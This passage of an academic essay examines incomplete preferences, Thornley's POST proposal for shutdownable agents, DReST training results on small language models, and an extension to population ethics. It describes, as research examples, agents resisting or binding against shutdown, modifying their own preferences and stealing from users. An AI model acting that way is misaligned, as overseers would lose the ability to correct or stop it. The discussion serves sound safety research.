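Petersen proves that an agent using this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result holds when the agent knows everything about the choices ahead. It also holds under uncertainty, even if the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards, as long as the agent reasons backwards from its later choices. Wentworth had suggested that counterexamples to the contract argument work only because their decision trees are small and leave out most of the trades a real agent might face. Petersen replied that the theorems place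 no limit on the size of the tree.

### Trammelling

An agent with incomplete preferences that avoids dominated plans might still end up behaving just like an agent with complete preferences. Each option it turns down restricts what it may choose later, and after enough choices these restrictions might leave no gaps in its preferences in practice. Petersen calls this trammelling.

An agent's preferences can become more complete when it meets options it did not foresee. Suppose the agent is initially free to choose either A or B. It chooses A over C, believing the choice is final, and then discovers that it could still switch to B. An extended version of Petersen's rule now requires it to keep A, because it knowingly passed up C, which it prefers to B.

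Petersen proves that trammelling does not occur if the newly discovered choices involve only options the agent already knew about. If new options appear, trammelling has a limit. When the options divide into classes, and two options are comparable exactly when they are in the same class, the agent can always choose freely among the best options of the different classes. The proofs for unforeseen choices do not cover chance events.

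This limit applies to Bader's view of population, on which each population size forms such a class. The agent can still choose freely between the best world with a million people and the best with two million, however many worlds it has turned down. The critical-range view has no such classes. A world with people at 5 and 9 is better than both A and C, so it is comparable with each, but A and C are not comparable with each other. Petersen's bound therefore doesn't cover the critical-range view, and it is an open question how much of that view's neutrality would remain after a long series of surprises.

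Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs when the agent knows its decision tree in advance. The argument is conceptual and uses the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have chosen the water. Wentworth objected in the comments that this merely "frontloads" the trammelling, because the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replied that the set of plans the agent may choose from has not shrunk, and that the same agent, given the same options again, might choose differently.

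### Whether the policy amounts to complete preferences

Wentworth's objection is hard to dismiss when the choices are about population. Suppose an agent knows that it will have five chances to add a person, at welfare levels 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Adding the person at 4 and refusing the person at 6 is worse than doing the reverse, because the number of people is the same and total welfare is lower. Petersen's rule excludes any such plan. The remaining plans all add everyone above some level and nobody below it, as an agent with a single critical level would. Bader's view gives the same result, since it ranks populations of the same size by total welfare.

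The agent's preferences still don't determine where the cut-off falls, so the agent might add all five people, none, or any number in between. But once it has chosen a plan, an observer will see it treat some additions as good and others as bad. Incomplete preferences therefore wouldn't make an AI system consistently neutral about adding people. The agent's initial freedom to choose among plans may be enough for other purposes. Petersen's defence is that Thornley's proposal needs an agent with no reason to shift probability from one permitted outcome to another, and that an agent choosing among permitted plans has no such reason.

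This difference also shows up in choices between gambles. Suppose an agent has turned down C for A and must now choose between A for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of B. If it had formed a preference for A over B, it would reject the gamble. Thornley's policy lets it accept, because the gamble is not worse than C. At a critical level of 8, for example, the gamble is worth −3.4 and C is worth −5. The policy forbids the gamble only when the chance of B exceeds one half, because C then beats it at every level in the range, so the agent can accept a small chance of B even though it refuses B for certain.

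Whether the agent has completed its preferences then depends partly on what a preference is. Thornley thinks that if preferring A to B just means reliably choosing A, an agent that follows the policy forms a preference. If it also means taking opportunities to make A more likely and B less likely, the agent need not have one. The second definition seems more useful for predicting what a powerful system will do, because much of the worry about AI systems is that they will try to make some outcomes more likely than others.

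### Resolute choice in artificial agents

Resolute choice means sticking to a plan because one has adopted it, and Gustafsson rejects six versions of it. Some versions require the agent to act against its preferences at the moment of choice. Others require it to revise its preferences, which Gustafsson thinks concedes that the original ones were irrational. The version closest to Thornley's policy is the Conservative Approach, on which the agent follows its plan as long as it doesn't prefer to deviate. Gustafsson accepts that if rationality required this, the money pump against incomplete preferences would fail.

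But Gustafsson doesn't think rationality requires it. An agent that has given up C for A can no longer get C. The lost chance is a sunk cost, and since the agent has no preference between A and B, taking B doesn't seem irrational.

This may be right about rationality, but Thornley points out that a prediction about AI systems needs a different premise, which is that advanced agents will in fact ignore the options they have passed up. If developers can train an agent to take account of those options, the premise is false for that agent, whatever philosophers conclude about sunk costs. The habit of taking account of them should also be fairly stable. An agent following Thornley's policy never has a reason to abandon it when the time comes to act, unlike an agent that has promised to act against its own preferences. Looking ahead also gives the agent a reason to keep the policy, because without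 it the agent might end up with B when it could have had C.

The policy has drawbacks that a utility function avoids. The agent must remember what it has turned down, or at least which plan it is following. It also needs a fallback for when an option unexpectedly becomes unavailable. If it gives up C for A, and A then becomes impossible, every remaining option may be worse than C, and Thornley's policy as worded would forbid them all. These drawbacks might lead a training process to favour complete preferences. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suggests that a formal model of how an AI system makes decisions sometimes matters less than what goals, if any, it is likely to develop. The money-pump arguments don't settle which goals those will be, because an agent can avoid exploitation either with complete preferences or with incomplete ones and a suitable policy.

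## Thornley's proposal and whether it carries over to populations

Thornley wants AI systems to have incomplete preferences so that they are easy to switch off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) poses the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This is hard because an agent can usually achieve more of almost any goal by staying on. Thornley proves that, under conditions that look innocuous, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice to do so.

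If an agent with complete preferences has no preference about when it shuts down, it must be indifferent, and a small improvement to one option is enough to break indifference. An agent that is indifferent between making one paperclip before an early shutdown and two before a late one will prefer three before a late shutdown to one before an early shutdown, so it has a reason to delay shutdown whenever that would bring a third paperclip. A preferential gap avoids this problem, which also arose when a neutral addition had to leave the world exactly as good as before.

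### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. An agent with POST has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, it may prefer two paperclips to one if shutdown comes at the same time in both cases, but it has no preference between either of these and any number of paperclips with a later shutdown.

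Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would reliably choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. This definition allows for gaps in the agent's preferences, which appear when the choice stays random even after one option is slightly improved.

It would be alarming if the agent also chose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown. Thornley argues that a competent agent won't, because it is never certain when it will shut down. Resisting might make a late shutdown 99% likely and allowing might make it 1% likely, but early and late shutdown both remain possible either way. An agent that gave some shutdown time zero probability could never raise that probability by updating on evidence, and would accept absurd bets against that time. So in deployment, the agent always chooses between lotteries that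 give some probability to exactly the same shutdown times.

To assess these lotteries, Thornley first extends POST from trajectories to lotteries. If two lotteries share no trajectory lengths, the agent has no preference between any outcome of one and any outcome of the other, so it should have no preference between the lotteries.

Thornley's next premise is that competent agents will not pay to shift probability between options when they have no preference between them. Suppose an ice-cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel, you have no preference among the flavours, and the server offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. Thornley thinks you would refuse. Training should encourage such refusals too, since users don't want an agent to spend their money on making one of two equally acceptable outcomes more likely.

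This premise requires more than incomplete preferences. The agent with two utility functions for ice cream, one favouring richness and the other freshness, has a gap between pistachio and mint. A small bribe to make pistachio more likely is worth paying according to the richness function but not the freshness function. The agent therefore has no preference about paying, whereas Thornley's premise requires it to prefer not to pay.

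Length neutrality follows from this premise. The agent has no preference between lotteries that differ in length, so it never spends resources to shift probability from one length to another. In Thornley's example, a paperclip-making agent allows shutdown rather than spend a paperclip's worth of resources on resisting.

| Option | Paperclips if length is 1 | Paperclips if length is 2 | Expected total |
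|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. But allowing it gives one more paperclip at each length, so an agent with length neutrality would allow it.

The argument applies only if resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off at some length and better off at none. Thornley thinks this is almost always so, because resisting uses up resources the agent could have used for its goals. One exception is an agent that happens to build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button, though having several independent buttons would guard against this. Another is an agent that would take successfully resisting as evidence that it is powerful and can make more paperclips. Thornley replies that succeeding with little effort would be even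 stronger evidence of power, so this agent would put very little effort into resisting.

### Complete preferences in deployment

Length neutrality leaves many choices open. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first option is better if it shuts down early and the second if it shuts down late, so length neutrality gives no verdict. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, on which the agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y when

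Σ uₗ(Xₗ) > Σ uₗ(Yₗ)

Here Xₗ is what X offers given that the length is l, and uₗ is the agent's utility function for trajectories of that length. Investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests. The derivation assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms within each length, along with transitivity and a weakened form of independence across lengths. Developers can set the relative scales of the utility functions by training the agent to be indifferent between particular gambles.

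The formula does not include the probabilities of the lengths, so the agent maximises expected utility as if it were certain that it could not affect when it shuts down, though its actual beliefs can be accurate. Thornley points out that its preferences are then complete over every choice it will face in deployment. The gaps matter in training, where they lead the agent to ignore the probabilities of different lengths. Even if capable agents tend to complete their preferences, this agent has no gaps to close among its actual options.

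It does violate independence, however. Thornley gives an example in which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery reverses their order of preference. Thornley also accepts that the threat of money pumps might lead such an agent to modify its own preferences, but replies that self-modification would probably be difficult and use up resources, and that the agent would do it in the way that used the fewest, which people would be likely to notice.

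The agent can also gain by making the time of its shutdown depend on its luck. In one example, a money-making agent can build a robot that will prevent early shutdown if the agent's prospects turn out to be good. The robot raises the agent's expected earnings given a late shutdown from $2.50 to about $3.33 and doesn't change them given an early one, so the agent builds it if it is free but not if it costs $1. Thornley thinks an agent with a cheap way to bind itself would probably commit to shutting down immediately unless it gets the very best news, and considers this fairly benign.

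### Training agents with DReST

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train agents to satisfy POST with a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent goes through the same environment 32 times. The reward for each run depends on how much the agent achieves, as a share of the most it could achieve at the trajectory length it chose, and shrinks as the agent repeats a length. Because the agent can't tell the runs apart, it can't deliberately alternate between lengths, so its best policy is to pick one at random and then do as well as possible within it.

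Some of the agents collected coins in small grid mazes, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. In one maze, the best short trajectory collects a coin worth 2 and the best long one collects a coin worth 4, and DReST gives both the same reward before any discount. The researchers trained these agents with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. They also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts about tasks such as writing a policy memo. Each prompt offered a better and a worse result at the default running time, and a better and a worse result with extra time.

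The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 if it always picks the same length and 1 if it splits evenly between two. The usefulness score is the expected share of the available reward that the agent collects, given the length it chose. On mazes and tasks that the agents had not seen in training, the scores were:

| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
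|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |
| Qwen before DReST | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| Qwen after DReST | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Llama before DReST | 0.709 | 0.944 |
| Llama after DReST | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The maze agents trained with DReST were more useful on new mazes than the ordinary agents, although the ordinary agents had done better on the training mazes. The researchers suspect that random choice helped prevent overfitting.

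These scores measure POST. To test length neutrality, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives the language models 500 prompts in which they can give up some of their score to change the chances of early and late shutdown. In one, a model drafting a mayor's speech has a 60% chance of early shutdown, with a score of 4, and a 40% chance of late shutdown, with a score of 9. It can cut the chance of early shutdown to 30% by giving up a point whether shutdown comes early or late, which raises its expected score from 6 to 6.5. After DReST training, Qwen's mean probability of making such a trade was 0.30, down from 0.62, and Llama's was 0.23, down from 0.42. The share of prompts on which the trade was the most likely answer fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama.

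This is evidence for Thornley's derivation, because the training prompts contained no probabilities. But length neutrality requires the agent never to pay. A model that paid 30% of the time would have no preference about paying under Thornley's behavioural definition. It would almost never pay if it always gave its most likely answer, but it would still pay fairly often if it sampled its answers.

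Control prompts tested whether the models had merely learned to leave shutdown alone. Qwen favoured changing the shutdown probabilities when this improved the score at each length, and was close to indifferent when it had no effect on the score. Llama was reluctant to change them even when doing so would have improved the score at each length, so it had learned something broader than length neutrality. The experiments used short written scenarios, and nobody yet knows whether the training would work in capable agents that could actually interfere with their own shutdown.

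### The cost in performance

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the method sacrifices too much performance. In a maze where delaying shutdown lets the agent reach far more coins, an agent trained with DReST delays only about half the time, yet it can get a perfect usefulness score. Adding coins reachable only after the default shutdown time can make the loss arbitrarily large. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they go to jail, ignoring that paying makes jail less likely. Thorstad also doubts that current arguments show shutdown resistance to be dangerous enough to justify the loss.

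Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. You should pay, because you would rather lose $10 than your windscreen. An agent with POST has no such preference between trajectories of different lengths, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This defends the agent's consistency, but its user may still want the longer trajectory. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their usefulness score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which they plan to test.

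Part of the loss should disappear in deployment, where the agent no longer picks lengths at random and can make long-term investments. Users can also let it run longer. The rest of the loss comes from a kind of recklessness. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent that cares only about its user's bank balance steals $2 instead of earning $1, although stealing raises the chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99% and would probably cost the user a further $100. Thornley answers that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and that they can then retrain it to avoid theft.

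In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) place the gaps in the human's preferences instead. Their robot has to learn a person's preferences and tries to satisfy them. A person forced to choose between options they find incomparable may choose differently on different occasions and so look error-prone. A robot that is sure it knows what they want will then never defer to them. Letting the person report incomparability removes this problem, and deferring to a rational person is then never worse than the robot's other options. They handle shutdown separately, by having the robot rank obeying a shutdown instruction above everything else, so that no amount of success at its task can outweigh it. How to build this ranking into a real system remains open.

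### From lengths to population sizes

Thornley calls POST an analogue of Bader's view, on which one can rank two populations only if they contain the same number of people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also recommends considering AI systems whose preferences are coherent locally but fit no overall utility function. So one might try to make an AI system neutral about adding people by training it to have preferences only between populations of the same size. Thornley doesn't propose this, and how such an agent would behave is inferred from the conditions above.

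Suppose the agent can either do nothing or act in a way that makes a large population more likely and lowers welfare by one unit whatever happens.

| Option | Welfare if population is small | Welfare if population is large | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 (probability 0.9) | 20 (probability 0.1) | 11 |
| Act | 9 (probability 0.1) | 19 (probability 0.9) | 18 |

The agent does nothing, for the same reason that the paperclip-maker allows shutdown. It would also do nothing if acting made the small population more likely. It would therefore make no such sacrifice to avert extinction or to prevent growth.

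People who think that adding people is neutral should welcome this in some cases. Suppose the small population is the people now alive, with a total welfare of 10, and the large one adds others who also have a total of 10. Acting would then make the people now alive worse off so that more people are likely to exist. Bader's ranking is greedy, so when outcomes are certain, the new people could stop this loss from making things worse. They can't do so here, because the agent counts the loss at each population size.

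The agent does much worse when a small population is the result of a disaster. Suppose an asteroid will probably kill everyone. The people now alive have a total welfare of 10 if it hits and 16 if it misses, in which case later generations add another 4. Deflecting it lowers the total welfare of the people now alive by 1 either way and cuts the chance of a hit from 90% to 10%. Their expected welfare rises from 10.6 to 14.4, but the numbers in the table are unchanged. The agent does nothing because the size of the population depends on whether the asteroid hits, and the agent disregards the probabilities of sizes. Neutrality about adding people was never meant to imply indifference to the deaths of people who already exist. Road safety is less of a problem, since a safer road saves lives at almost any eventual population size.

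Someone who holds a critical-range view would disagree with the agent even without an asteroid. Suppose the small population contains two people, the large one contains four, and the range runs from 2 to 8. At a critical level of 2, acting is better, with an expected value of 10.4 against 6.6 for doing nothing. At 8, acting is worse, with −12.4 against −6.6. This person therefore has no preference between acting and doing nothing, just as the ice-cream agent had none about the bribe. So someone can accept that many additions are neutral without sharing the agent's firm refusal to pay.

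The stronger condition creates another danger. Suppose the people now alive have a total welfare of 10 if nobody comes after them. If others do, the total will be 100 if conditions turn out well and 40 if they turn out badly, with equal probability. Either way, there is a 1% chance that nobody will come after them. The agent scores the two population sizes at 10 and 70, which sum to 80. Suppose it can commit in advance to raising that chance to 99% if conditions turn out badly. Almost every large population will then be one in which things went well, so that size scores about 99 and the sum rises to about 109. The agent would make this commitment even if it reduced welfare by 5 units whatever happened, although it raises the overall chance that nobody comes after the present generation from 1% to 50%. Thornley can call the equivalent commitment benign because it only switches off a machine,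 but here retraining the agent later would not bring back the lost generations.

If the agent knew exactly which population each option would produce, POST would have it choose between sizes at random. Neutrality about adding people permits either choice but gives no reason to choose randomly, and most people would presumably rather leave the decision to prospective parents. Random choice may matter less if competent agents are never certain about population size, since they would then choose randomly only in training. Training is also harder here. Thornley expects POST to be easy to reward accurately because developers can observe when an agent shuts down. They can't observe how many people will eventually live because of a policy, so they would have to train on invented cases and hope that the agent behaves the same way in real ones.
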